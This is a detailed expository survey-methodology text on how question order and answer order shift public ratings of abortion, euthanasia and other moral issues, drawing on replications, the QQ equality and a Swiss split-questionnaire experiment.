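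Support for the married woman's abortion was 60.7% when that question came first and 48.1% when it came second. That is a form distance of 0.13, although every respondent heard the same words. The order made almost no difference to the birth-defect question, which had 84% support when asked first and 83% when asked second.

Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated this experiment and another on political donations between 2013 and 2015. Their 25,640 respondents came from 14 probability samples in 12 countries.

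| Sample | Married woman, question first | Married woman, question second | Change in points | Birth defect, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1979 (original) | 60.7% | 48.1% | −12.6 | 84.0% |
| US (Gallup) | 65.0% | 54.8% | −10.2 | 72.9% |
| US (TESS) | 56.3% | 50.8% | −5.5 | 69.2% |
| Canada | 80.1% | 72.1% | −8.0 | 88.0% |
| Netherlands | 72.7% | 60.8% | −11.9 | 91.4% |
| United Kingdom | 76.8% | 64.1% | −12.7 | 89.4% |
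| Iceland | 86.2% | 75.8% | −10.4 | 95.1% |
| Germany (GIP) | 80.2% | 59.6% | −20.6 | 91.5% |
| Germany (GESIS) | 77.7% | 56.9% | −20.8 | 89.4% |
| Portugal | 66.4% | 52.0% | −14.4 | 88.4% |
| Taiwan | 77.3% | 66.3% | −11.0 | 94.0% |
| Japan | 41.2% | 42.9% | +1.7 | 67.0% |
| Denmark | 91.5% | 81.6% | −9.9 | 91.4% |
| Norway | 85.9% | 75.2% | −10.7 | 85.9% |
| Sweden | 93.4% | 90.0% | −3.4 | 95.3% |

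Support for the married woman fell in 13 of the 14 new samples. The 5.5-point fall in the second American sample could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it is also compatible with the 10.2-point fall in the first. The two German samples came from separate panels and had almost the same form distance, about 0.21. Support on the birth-defect question never changed by more than 3.5 points, and the change was statistically significant only in Norway.

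Japan is the exception. Unlike in the other surveys, interviewers there asked all the questions face to face, and they asked whether an abortion would be "OK" rather than whether it should be legal. Either difference could explain the missing effect, as could something about Japanese opinion.

Countries ranked roughly the same in both orders, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of percentages. Stark and colleagues conclude that researchers comparing countries would reach nearly identical conclusions with either order. That is true of the whole list but not of every pair of countries. Support in the first German sample was 3 points above the British figure when the question about the married woman came first, but 4.5 points below it when the question about the birth defect came first.

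### Why support for the married woman falls

Schuman and Presser favoured subtraction as the explanation. People don't normally ask the same thing twice in conversation, so respondents who have just answered a question about birth defects may assume that the next question is about women with other reasons. If the question about the married woman comes first, some respondents may count a possible defect among the reasons for not wanting another child. The case for abortion looks weaker when they have already set that reason aside.

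If this is right, the drop should occur only among people who think a birth defect justifies abortion, because nobody else has anything to subtract. Tom W. Smith tested this with the 1979 data in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*. Among people who accepted abortion for a birth defect, support for allowing the married woman an abortion was 69.2% when the question about her came first and 56.1% when it came second. Among people who rejected it, support fell by almost the same amount, from 19.2% to 6.4%. But that second drop is based on very few people, with 10 of 52 saying yes when the question came first and 3 of 47 when it came second.

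Two other findings count against subtraction. Bishop and two colleagues asked people in 1985 why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman, and nobody mentioned birth defects. This is suggestive at best, because people don't always know what influenced them. Subtraction also takes some mental effort, so Stark and colleagues expected a larger effect among educated respondents. They found no consistent difference within countries, and when they pooled all the samples, the effect was, if anything, smaller among the educated.

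The main alternative to subtraction is perceptual contrast. A medium weight feels light to someone who has just put down a heavy one, and similarly, not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason for an abortion after a question about a serious birth defect. Perceptual contrast fits Smith's figures better, because even people who reject both reasons can see that one is stronger. Survey researchers also use "contrast" more broadly, for any case in which an earlier question pushes later answers away from its topic, and they call the opposite effect "assimilation".

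Stark and colleagues tried to test both explanations at once. They argued that each requires people to see a birth defect as the better reason for an abortion, and they measured this by comparing support for each abortion among people who were asked about it first. Support did not differ significantly in Denmark, Norway or Sweden, so no order effect should have appeared there, but one appeared in all three. The effect was also no larger in countries where the difference was larger, and Japan, which had the largest difference at almost 26 points, showed no effect.

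Stark and colleagues suggest that a yes/no question may be too crude to detect the difference in Scandinavia, because someone can accept both reasons and still find one more compelling. If so, the contrast explanation could still hold, and a rating scale could test this. Subtraction raises a further problem for the test. If people who are asked about the married woman first do include birth defects among her possible reasons, support for her should be high, perhaps as high as for the birth defect. Equal support when each question is asked first therefore doesn't show that people find the two reasons equally good.

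Smith proposes a third explanation, which he calls redefinition. After answering the question about a specific medical problem, respondents notice that the question about the married woman mentions no special circumstances and assume it is about a woman who simply doesn't want another child. This would affect all respondents, whatever they think about birth defects. The explanation would also fit the Scandinavian results, because it doesn't require the birth defect question to get more support when asked first.

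How to interpret the 12.6 points depends on which explanation is right. Under subtraction or redefinition, respondents in the two halves are in effect answering different questions, while under contrast they understand the question the same way but judge it differently. A survey could test this by stating in the question that the baby is healthy. If the order effect then disappeared, it must have come from how people filled in the missing details.

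### Treating both sides alike

A larger order effect appeared in a 1948 survey of Americans. When this question came first, 37% said that Communist reporters should be allowed into the United States to send news home. Among people who had already been asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said so, a form distance of 0.36.

The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness, which makes it hard for people to refuse the other side a right they have already claimed for their own. This is an assimilation effect, whereas the abortion result is a contrast effect. The rise in Norwegian support for assisted dying after respondents had rated more controversial cases is also a contrast effect.

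The effect was smaller when Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. Smith's counts imply that 57% would admit Communist reporters when that question came first and 76% when it came second. (The column headings in his table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow his text.) The more recent replication project that tested "forbid" and "not allow" in 36 samples also ran the reporters experiment, usually with North Korea as the Communist country. Only 36% of the samples gave a statistically significant result, but 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people, and the pooled result was clear.

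Stark and colleagues tested evenhandedness by asking whether labour unions, and whether businesses, should be permitted to spend money to help elect or defeat candidates. In 1947, 23% of Americans had said yes for unions and 13% for businesses when each was asked about first. When each was asked about second, support fell to 16% for unions and rose to 24% for businesses. If a wish to be fair causes these shifts, they should occur only where people favour one side to begin with.

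That is largely what they found. In four of the 11 new samples, people rated unions and businesses about equally, and the order had no significant effect. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, unions had more support, and asking about them first raised support for businesses by 4 to 6 points. In Denmark and Taiwan, businesses had more support, and asking about them first raised support for unions by 5 points. Iceland was the only exception, with support rising for businesses, which were already more popular. Evenhandedness passes the kind of test that subtraction and contrast failed. But it can't explain the abortion result, because the earlier question moved those two sets of answers further apart.

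### The QQ equality

All these experiments compare percentages for one question at a time. Looking at both answers together reveals a pattern that holds in many surveys. The share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other is about the same in both orders, even when the order changes support for each question. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, derived this pattern in advance and called it the QQ equality, for "quantum question". If A and B are the questions, and p(A yes, B no) is the share who first say yes to A and then no to B, the equality is

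$$p(A_{yes},B_{no})+p(A_{no},B_{yes})=p(B_{yes},A_{no})+p(B_{no},A_{yes})$$

The left side comes from people who answered A first, and the right side from people who answered B first. Wang and Busemeyer call the difference between the two sides q, which is zero if the equality holds.

Their main example is a Gallup poll of 1,002 adults from September 1997. It asked whether Bill Clinton was "honest and trustworthy" and then asked the same about Al Gore, or the reverse. These are the results for people who said yes or no to both questions:

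| | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Yes to Gore only | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Different answers to the two questions | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Clinton did about 5 points better when his question came second, and Gore did about 9 points worse when his came second. The share of people who gave different answers about the two men differed by only 0.3 points between the two orders. The order mostly affected how many people said yes to both questions and how many said no to both, and one of those shares rose about as much as the other fell.

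Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues later tested the equality on 72 datasets. According to Busemeyer and Wang (2015), two were laboratory experiments and 70 were national US surveys, most with more than 1,000 participants. Of the surveys, 66 were Pew surveys chosen without regard to their results. Costello and Watts reproduce the main findings in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. The Pew surveys showed significant order effects overall (p = 0.0004) but no significant departure from the equality (p = 0.46). Across all 72 datasets, the change in "yes to both" correlated at −0.82 with the change in "no to both". If the equality held exactly, every dataset would fall on a line with a slope of −1.

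This is impressive for a prediction with no adjustable numbers, but many of the 72 datasets are weak tests of it. As measured in that analysis, q can't be larger than the order effect, so the equality holds almost automatically when order makes little difference. Only 17 of the datasets had an order effect above 0.10 (the effect for Clinton and Gore was 0.15). The main evidence for the equality is that q stayed small in those 17 even as the order effects grew.

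One of the four non-Pew polls clearly violates the equality. Gallup asked in 1999 whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and q was 0.15. Wang and Busemeyer's explanation was that the equality assumes only the previous question and its answer change the context, but Gallup had told respondents about each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him.

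### The abortion pair breaks the equality

In the 1979 abortion experiment, no new information came between the questions, so it can't explain a departure from the equality. Smith gives enough detail to calculate q. When the question about the married woman came first, 28.9% of respondents gave different answers to the two questions. When the question about the birth defect came first, 37.9% did. If the equality were true, a difference of 9 points would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

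The German results are stronger evidence, even though only the separate percentages for each question are available. In the first German sample, when the question about the married woman came first, 19.8% said no to abortion in her case and 8.2% said no in the case of a birth defect. Anyone who gave different answers must have said no to one of the two, so at most 28.0% did. In the other order, 91.5% said yes for the birth defect and 59.6% for the married woman, so at least 31.9% gave different answers. The two shares therefore differ by at least 3.9 points. The gap would be that small only if nobody who was asked about the married woman first rejected both abortions, and everyone in the other group who rejected abortion for a birth defect also rejected it for the married woman. If about the same share of each group rejected both, the gap would be about 21 points.

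The QQ equality fails for the abortion questions because the order affects answers to only one of them. When the birth-defect question comes first, some people who would otherwise have said yes to both questions say yes to that one and no to the one about the married woman, which produces more mixed answers. Respondents to the Clinton and Gore questions mainly switched between yes to both and no to both. The QQ equality is therefore not a general rule for predicting order effects on moral questions.

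Even when the equality holds, it reveals little about how people think. Wang and Busemeyer derived it from the mathematics of quantum theory, in which one measurement can change the result of the next. They model a person's opinion as an arrow in a space of possible views, and giving an answer turns the arrow towards the view just expressed. They don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) argues that the equality can be satisfied without any quantum ideas, and Costello and Watts offer an explanation using ordinary probability with random noise and priming.

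Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, which also tries the equality on a language model, proves the objection with a simple example. Suppose that a share r of people just repeat their first answer when they reach the second question, while the rest answer the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the shares who say yes to A and B in first place, the share who give different answers is

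$$(1-r)\,[\,a(1-b)+b(1-a)\,]$$

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly. Repetition doesn't fully explain the order effects either, because it predicts larger effects where the two questions start further apart, and the survey data show almost no such relationship.

The simplest version of the quantum model also fits the data poorly. In *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015) showed that it also predicts that the chance of a yes to B after a yes to A must equal the chance of a yes to A after a yes to B. In the Clinton and Gore poll, those chances were 92% and 74%. The prediction failed in the vast majority of the datasets they examined, which leaves only more complicated versions of the model.

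### People who change their answer within one survey

Some researchers look for order effects by asking the same people twice. In a 2021 web survey, 2,489 US adults answered the same question on abortion at the beginning and the end, choosing between legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most and illegal in all. In between, they answered questions on abortion laws, particular circumstances, and penalties for illegal abortion. By the end, 23.2% had changed their answer. The share was 21.1% among those who took the survey in English and 39.6% among those who took it in Spanish.

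People often give different answers to a repeated question even when nothing has influenced them, so the 23.2% can't be read as the effect of the questions in between. The four options had no middle, so someone who thinks abortion should be legal in about half of cases could reasonably pick either "legal in most" or "illegal in most". Others misread the question or click carelessly. If each person had a one-in-eight chance each time of picking an option next to the one that best fits their view, over 20% would change their answer even if the questions in between had no effect.

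A control group would separate the effect of context from ordinary unreliability in people's answers. A random half of the sample could answer questions on an unrelated subject between the two abortion questions. If 20% of that half also changed their answer, unreliability would account for most of the 23.2% who changed theirs in this survey. The survey had no such group, and the researchers acknowledge that unreliability may matter more than context.

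The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. More people moved towards restriction (12.6%) than towards permission (10.6%), and the overall distribution changed by more than chance would explain, so something systematic probably happened during the survey. The content of the questions may have caused the shift, but without a control group, it could also have been caused by tiredness or by answering a second time.

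Of the 578 respondents who changed their answers, 77 (about 3% of the whole sample) said the survey was the reason. Some said they had not known that people sought abortions because of the baby's sex, and others said that imagining themselves in the situations had made them more permissive. These accounts make it plausible that the questions swayed some people in each direction. But only the net shift matters for a model that aims to match the distribution of answers, and that shift was far smaller than the 23.2% of respondents who changed their answers.

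### The same question in two lists

A mistake in an American telephone survey led to a better test. In April 2019, the Public Religion Research Institute accidentally asked 1,100 adults twice whether small business owners should be allowed to refuse service to gay or lesbian people on religious grounds. *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions* (Greenberg, Huff and colleagues, 2021) reports that 38% supported allowing refusals the first time and 30% the second.

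The first list was about LGBTQ rights in general, including same-sex marriage and military service by transgender people. The second asked whether businesses should be able to refuse various groups, including African Americans, Jews and Muslims. The first list offered four levels of support as answers, while the second offered only yes or no. Everyone answered the lists in the same order, so the 8-point difference alone doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

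The order within each list was random, however, and this allows a proper comparison. When the question about gay and lesbian people opened its list, support was 42% in the first list and 40% in the second, so the answer options probably made little difference. In the second list, support depended heavily on which group opened it:

| Group that opened the second list | Support for refusing gay and lesbian customers |
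|---|---|
| Gay and lesbian people | 40% |
| African Americans | 31% |
| Transgender people | 29% |
| Jewish people | 28% |
| Atheists | 25% |
| Muslims | 24% |

The differences among the last five rows may well be due to chance, since each row covers fewer than 200 people. The gap between the first row and the rest averages almost 13 points and is much harder to attribute to chance. Greenberg and colleagues think questions about the other groups led people to see refusal of service as discrimination rather than a matter of religious liberty. A wish to treat all groups alike would have much the same effect, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

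In the first list, support was 27% when the opening question was about requiring transgender people to use the bathroom of their sex at birth, and between 37% and 42% when any other question came first. Greenberg and colleagues offer no explanation specific to the 27% result, and it needs repeating because so few people saw each version.

Randomising the order, a common practice, spreads the effect of any particular sequence across the list, but it doesn't remove the influence of the list as a whole. The 30% is an average over many orders, and in most of them respondents had already considered another group. A list with different groups could give a different average.

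### How common order effects are

The experiments above are famous because they found order effects. Smith describes two broader searches that covered questions nobody had expected to be sensitive to order. In a 1971 Detroit survey, Schuman and Presser compared answers to 113 attitude questions that followed different earlier questions in different versions, and judged that about three showed a real effect. Smith did the same for 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey and found about six. These searches therefore found an effect in roughly one question in every 40 to 60.

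He considers this an underestimate. Order effects are most likely between closely related questions, and both surveys kept most of those together in a fixed order. Experiments that vary related questions find effects more often. *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* describes a telephone survey that varied which questions came before those on abortion, welfare spending, missile defence and US aid to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The earlier questions changed the answers on three of the four issues.

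Smith also reports that the effect of question order on support for aid to the Contras can depend heavily on what respondents already think. Some people first answered questions on Cuba, and others on the Vietnam War. Among those who agreed most with the statements on Cuba, 57.9% supported aid after the Cuba questions and 38.5% after the Vietnam ones. Among those who agreed least, the figures were 26.2% and 17.2%. An order effect measured across a whole population can therefore understate the effect in some groups and overstate it in others.

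Order effects also tend to weaken when unrelated questions separate the related ones, and sometimes only the first item of a list is affected. In one experiment that Smith describes, questions about feeling alienated from society lowered people's confidence in major companies, the first of 13 institutions on a list, but had no significant effect on the other twelve. If moral questions behave in the same way, the religion questions that precede the World Values Survey's questions about which acts are justifiable would mainly affect the first item, on claiming government benefits. For homosexuality, abortion and euthanasia, which come later, the acts listed just before them would affect answers more than the religion questions would.

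Smith suspects that order effects within such lists are "probably even typical". Surveys usually keep a list in the same order from one wave to the next, so the effects stay constant and nobody notices them.

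## A randomised test inside the values surveys' own list of moral questions

In 2017, the Swiss team of the European Values Study changed the justifiable battery because it wanted to move an hour-long interview to the web, where people tire of long questionnaires. It gave some respondents the questions in two shorter sessions. Sobrino Piazza's master's thesis at the University of Lausanne, *Split questionnaire design* (2019), used this to test whether people answer 15 moral questions the same way in one list as in two.

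### How the team split the list

The team drew 6,800 adults at random from the Swiss population register and asked them to fill in a questionnaire themselves, online or on paper. It randomly assigned 2,000 to full-length questionnaires and 4,800 to short ones. For the short ones, it sorted most of the questions into four blocks: family and work, religion and morality, society, and politics. Each person got two blocks plus a core of background questions, and the team invited those who finished to answer the other two blocks in a second session.

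The team put questions about mainly private acts, such as abortion and casual sex, in the block on religion and morality, and questions about acts that affect the public, such as cheating on taxes, in the block on society. Euthanasia belongs with the private acts, but there were more of those, so the team moved it to the society block to even out the numbers. It chose euthanasia because answers about it correlated most weakly with answers about the other private acts.

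People who got both blocks in one session saw the original list of 15 acts, while the others rated eight in one list and seven in another. Half of the full-length questionnaires also had the two shorter lists, separated by other questions. Sobrino Piazza compared 1,010 people who answered the whole list with 1,558 who answered both shorter ones.

For eight of the acts, the split changed which act people rated just before:

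| Act | Act before it, whole list | Act before it, split list | Average, whole | Average, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drugs | Cheating on taxes | None (opens the list) | 3.71 | 4.18 |
| Accepting a bribe | Soft drugs | Cheating on taxes | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Homosexuality | Accepting a bribe | Soft drugs | 7.78 | 7.87 |
| Euthanasia | Divorce | Accepting a bribe | 6.75 | 5.78 |
| Suicide | Euthanasia | Divorce | 4.45 | 4.78 |
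| Avoiding a fare | Casual sex | Euthanasia | 2.47 | 2.39 |
| Prostitution | Avoiding a fare | Casual sex | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Political violence | Artificial insemination | Avoiding a fare | 2.03 | 1.73 |

Only the averages for euthanasia, soft drugs, suicide and political violence differ significantly, and all four of these acts followed a different act in the changed order. Seven of the 15 acts, including abortion and divorce, still followed the same act, and none of their averages moved by more than 0.16 points. If the four shifts had fallen on the 15 acts at random, the chance that all four would fall on acts with a new predecessor would be about one in twenty.

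The result for suicide is the least secure of the four. Sobrino Piazza tested 15 averages, and with that many tests, chance alone would produce at least one difference as clear as the one for suicide about 6% of the time. The other three results are much too strong to explain by chance in this way.

### Calculating the form distances

Sobrino Piazza's appendix lists the percentage of people who chose each number from 1 to 10, which is enough to calculate the form distances in full. These are the figures for euthanasia, after removing the roughly 2% in each group who gave no answer and rescaling the rest to 100%:

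| Rating | Whole list | Split list | Difference in points | Running total of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never) | 8.7% | 13.7% | +5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | +1.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 6.3% | +2.6 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 3.6% | +1.1 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 18.0% | +1.4 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 5.5% | 6.5% | +1.0 | 13.1 |
| 7 | 8.4% | 11.1% | +2.7 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 18.2% | 15.5% | −2.8 | 13.0 |
| 9 | 9.5% | 7.5% | −2.0 | 11.0 |
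| 10 (always) | 23.2% | 12.2% | −11.0 | 0 |

The absolute differences add up to 31.6 points, and half of that, 15.8 points, gives a total variation distance of 0.16. The running totals add up to 97.2 points, so answers have to move 0.97 of a step on average. Dividing this by nine, the most steps possible, gives a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.11. The 0.97 is also the gap between the two averages, because the split list has more people at or below each point on the scale, so the running total never changes sign.

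Two samples from the same population would also differ a little. If p_k is the share of the population that would choose option k, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the samples, the total variation distance to expect from chance is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\,p_k(1-p_k)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

Each square root is the average size of the random gap on one option. For euthanasia, 992 people answered in the whole list and 1,521 in the split one. By chance alone, the shares choosing a rating of 10 would differ by about 1.2 percentage points, but they differ by 11. Adding up the random gaps for all ten options and halving the total gives 0.047. When a real difference is large, random error is about as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it, so subtracting 0.047 from the euthanasia figure of 0.16 would overcorrect. Chance probably adds less than 0.01 to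 that figure.

The same calculation for eight of the acts gives:

| Act | Total variation distance | Expected from chance | Normalised Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Soft drugs | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Abortion | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Political violence | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Suicide | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Prostitution | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Homosexuality | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
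| Divorce | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Whether the split changed the answers on abortion depends on the measure. The average rose by only 0.06 points, and the Wasserstein distance of 0.017 is close to the 0.013 expected by chance. But the total variation distance is twice what would be expected by chance, and differences this large across the ten options would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The main change was at the middle of the scale, where the share choosing 5 fell from 23% to 18%. Other ratings on both sides of 5 became more common, so the average barely changed. Answers on prostitution shifted in a similar but less regular way.

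For homosexuality, the distances are small enough to be due to chance, because two samples from one population would differ at least this much about 9% of the time. Half the respondents in each version chose 10. The divorce question shows no sign of any effect.

The largest Wasserstein distance here, 0.11, came from a survey that kept the wording and scale of every question the same. It is about a third of the average mismatch that Wedgwood and colleagues measured for language models.

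### Why the ratings moved

In the full list, soft drugs came third, after benefit fraud and tax cheating. Most people rated those two acts 1, meaning never justifiable, and 38% gave drugs a 1 as well. When drugs came first, 29% did. Sobrino Piazza calls this an initial frame of reference effect: people have nothing to compare the first act with, whereas they judge later acts against the earlier ones. She cites a 1979 experiment on attitudes to animals, in which items usually got their highest or lowest ratings when they came first. A model that gets one act per prompt always rates that act without earlier ones for comparison, as people did when drugs came first.

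In the whole list, euthanasia comes after homosexuality, abortion and divorce, which Swiss respondents rate between 6 and 8 on average. In the split version, it follows benefit fraud, tax cheating and bribery, which average about 2. Sobrino Piazza suggests that the split both removed items that had pulled euthanasia's rating up and added items that pulled it down. Both effects are assimilation, and the design can't separate them because the two changes were made at once. A third version, with euthanasia first in a list, would show how people rate it with neither set of items before it.

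She also found that euthanasia ratings became less closely tied to ratings of the private acts. The correlation with abortion fell from 0.46 to 0.27, and the correlation with suicide from 0.39 to 0.21. In a statistical grouping of the 15 acts, euthanasia moved from the group with abortion and divorce to the one with the death penalty, which was now in the same list. These changes may not mean that people had started to think of euthanasia as a different kind of issue. Most people with the split version rated euthanasia and abortion in separate sessions, and answers given on different days agree less closely even when opinions stay the same. This weaker agreement can't explain a drop of a whole point in an average rating, though.

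Suicide got lower ratings straight after the euthanasia question than without it. Sobrino Piazza's explanation resembles subtraction, the idea from the abortion experiments that people set aside a case they have just dealt with. The survey defines euthanasia as ending the life of the incurably sick, so someone who has just rated it may take "suicide" to mean the suicide of people who are not sick. Contrast would produce the same result, since suicide may look worse after a more widely accepted way of ending a life. Either way, question order could affect comparisons between countries, because the World Values Survey puts suicide immediately before euthanasia and the combined file from the two programmes includes both orders.

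For political violence, the length of the list may matter as much as its contents. It came 14th in the whole list, after artificial insemination, and sixth in the split version, after fare-dodging. Sobrino Piazza attributes its lower rating in the split version to the new comparison, but she also notes that people answering the whole list chose 5 more often on 12 of the 15 acts, as tired respondents might. On political violence, 8% chose 5 in the whole list and under 4% in the split one. If those extra 5s had all been 1s, that would account for almost two thirds of the 0.30-point shift. Fatigue could also explain the extra 5s on abortion, which came between homosexuality and divorce in both versions.

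All eight acts in the list of private matters got higher average ratings than in the whole list, and all seven in the other list got lower ones. Most of these shifts are too small to be significant individually, and they aren't independent, because the same people rated all the acts. Still, they suggest that mixing the two kinds of act brings their ratings slightly closer together. Researchers often average the private acts into a single permissiveness score, which can hide these shifts. Across the nine private acts (counting euthanasia), that score was 5.89 with the whole list and 5.92 with the split one, because the fall for euthanasia almost exactly cancelled the rises for the others.

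### Differences by religion and age

Survey researchers have long assumed that context affects people with strong views less. Sobrino Piazza therefore expected the split to change very religious people's answers less than other people's on acts that churches have traditionally condemned. She grouped respondents by how important they said God was in their lives, counting those who chose 10 out of 10 as the most religious and those who chose 1 as the least.

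| Average, whole list → split list | Most religious | In between | Least religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 4.60 → 4.10 | 6.93 → 5.81 | 7.70 → 6.55 |
| Soft drugs | 2.63 → 2.80 | 3.47 → 4.07 | 5.00 → 5.17 |
| Suicide | 2.89 → 3.37 | 4.37 → 4.69 | 5.70 → 5.77 |

The results for euthanasia fit her expectation, because the shift among the most religious was less than half as large as among the others and not significant. For suicide the pattern is reversed. She takes this as support for the subtraction explanation, reasoning that religious people are especially sensitive about ending a life. It seems more natural to read the reversal as evidence against that explanation. Only people who accept euthanasia have a justified case to set aside when they rate suicide, and the least religious accept it most. If subtraction were at work, their ratings of suicide should have changed the most,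 but they hardly changed.

The two versions produced a bigger difference among younger people than older people on both soft drugs and political violence. The average for soft drugs rose from 4.75 to 5.63 among people under 30, and from 2.37 to 2.67 among those aged 65 and over. The gap between the two age groups was 2.4 points with one version and 3.0 with the other. On political violence, the average fell by 0.46 among the young and by 0.15 among the old, who were already close to the bottom of the scale.

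These patterns are weaker than they look. Sobrino Piazza compared the two versions separately within each group and found a significant shift in some groups but not in others. That doesn't show that the groups reacted differently, because the same shift can be significant in a large group and not in a small one. Going by her standard errors, the shift doesn't differ significantly between the most and least religious, or between young and old. The clearest contrast is by education, where ratings of suicide rose by 0.59 among the least educated and fell by 0.22 among the most educated. That difference would be significant if it were the only comparison made. She also acknowledges that religious people are older on average and that her method can't separate the two influences. A regression with interaction terms would test the differences between groups directly and separate the influence of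 religion from that of age.

### How far to trust the result

The team assigned the questionnaires at random, but the comparison is not quite a clean split-ballot experiment because Sobrino Piazza could include only people who had answered all 15 items. To do so, 1,119 of the 1,558 people with the split version (72%) had to come back for a second session, compared with only 250 of the 1,010 with the whole list (25%). People who come back may be more patient or more interested in the subject.

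She checked for this by comparing the two groups on age, sex, nationality, region, education, religion, political orientation and several other characteristics. The only significant difference was in the share who placed themselves at 7 on the left-right scale, and one such result would be expected among so many comparisons. The dropouts also cannot explain the whole gap on euthanasia. In the four groups that rated the two lists in separate sessions, 291 people finished the first session but not the second. They would have had to rate euthanasia at about 12 on average, on a scale that ends at 10, to account for the gap. The gap on suicide is much smaller, so selection is harder to dismiss there.

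The split version changed more than the neighbouring acts. Most people who received it rated euthanasia in a session that didn't include the block on religion, and Sobrino Piazza did not analyse the effect of questions outside the list. Reminders of religion would presumably make people stricter about euthanasia, though, so removing them should have raised the rating rather than lowered it. Paper questionnaires also complicate the comparison, because they let people read the whole list before rating anything. *How to run long web surveys* (Pollien, Ernst Stähli and colleagues, 2018) reports that 28% of answers were on paper.

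Sobrino Piazza also worked with files dated September 2018, when the team was still preparing the data, so re-analysing the final version could give slightly different numbers. In *Questions in context*, Pollien, Ernst Stähli and colleagues had planned a fuller study to separate the effect of context from that of fatigue, by comparing people who answered the same questions after the same topic but at different points in a long questionnaire. ESRA's *Designing Questionnaires* (2019), from the programme of a European conference on survey research, lists a talk by Sobrino Piazza, Pollien and Roberts on the set of moral questions. No journal article on the experiment seems to have followed.

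### Comparable tests in other countries

The data for a replication already exist. *The European Values Study 2017* (Luijkx, Jónsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) reports that Germany, Iceland and the Netherlands also used the short questionnaires, with a centrally coordinated division into blocks, and that Germany and Iceland ran full-length versions alongside them. The data archive GESIS holds a file with 10,598 respondents from the four countries. Germany would be the best place to start because everyone there answered only once, so neither dropouts nor a gap between sessions could distort the comparison.

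*The Impact of Survey Mode Design and Questionnaire Length on Measurement Quality*, an analysis of the German data by Cernat, Sakshaug and colleagues, comes close. It compared the long and short questionnaires on 25 attitude scales. Most of the scales, including the one that contains euthanasia and abortion, worked much the same way in both. This is some evidence against a large effect in Germany, but the test was not designed to find one. About a third of the people who rated euthanasia in a short questionnaire would have had both blocks, and therefore the whole list, which dilutes any difference.

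A related experiment in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia placed questions on family duties either before or after questions on the roles of men and women. In *Studying the Context Effect of Family Norms on Gender Role Attitudes*, Maineri and Lomazzi found clear differences between the countries and suggest that the effect of context may depend on the culture. If that holds for moral questions too, the Swiss distance of 0.11 for euthanasia could be too high or too low for other countries.

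## Experiments that change the answer options and their order

In 1984, interviewers for the US General Social Survey gave people a card listing 13 qualities of children and asked which three were the most desirable. For two thirds of the sample, the list began with good manners and ended with being a good student. The others saw the same list in reverse. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, compared the answers of 1,351 people:

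| Quality | Place on usual card | Place on reversed card | Among top three, usual card | Among top three, reversed card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 9 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Obeys parents | 9 | 5 | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
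| Interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 2 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

People picked each of the six qualities nearest the ends of the list more often when it was near the top, which is a primacy effect. Good manners fell from the fifth most popular quality to the eleventh. If every pick counts as one answer, the total variation distance between the results from the two cards is 0.14, so about one pick in seven would have to change for the two sets to match. Chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.04.

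People with the usual card were better educated, so the assignment wasn't fully random. This imbalance probably hid part of the effect. Educated Americans tend to value consideration more and good manners less, so the imbalance alone would have pushed those two results in the opposite direction.

### Reading the options and hearing them

Krosnick and Alwin explain the result by satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good enough answer instead of looking for the best one. People reading a card usually start at the top. They think most clearly about the first options, look mainly for reasons to accept them, and may stop once they have found enough acceptable ones. They also judge the later options against the early ones.

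When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the second one interrupts any thinking about the first. People have time to think only after hearing the last option, which is also the freshest in their memory. Krosnick and Alwin therefore expect people to favour the first options when they read a list and the last options when they hear one.

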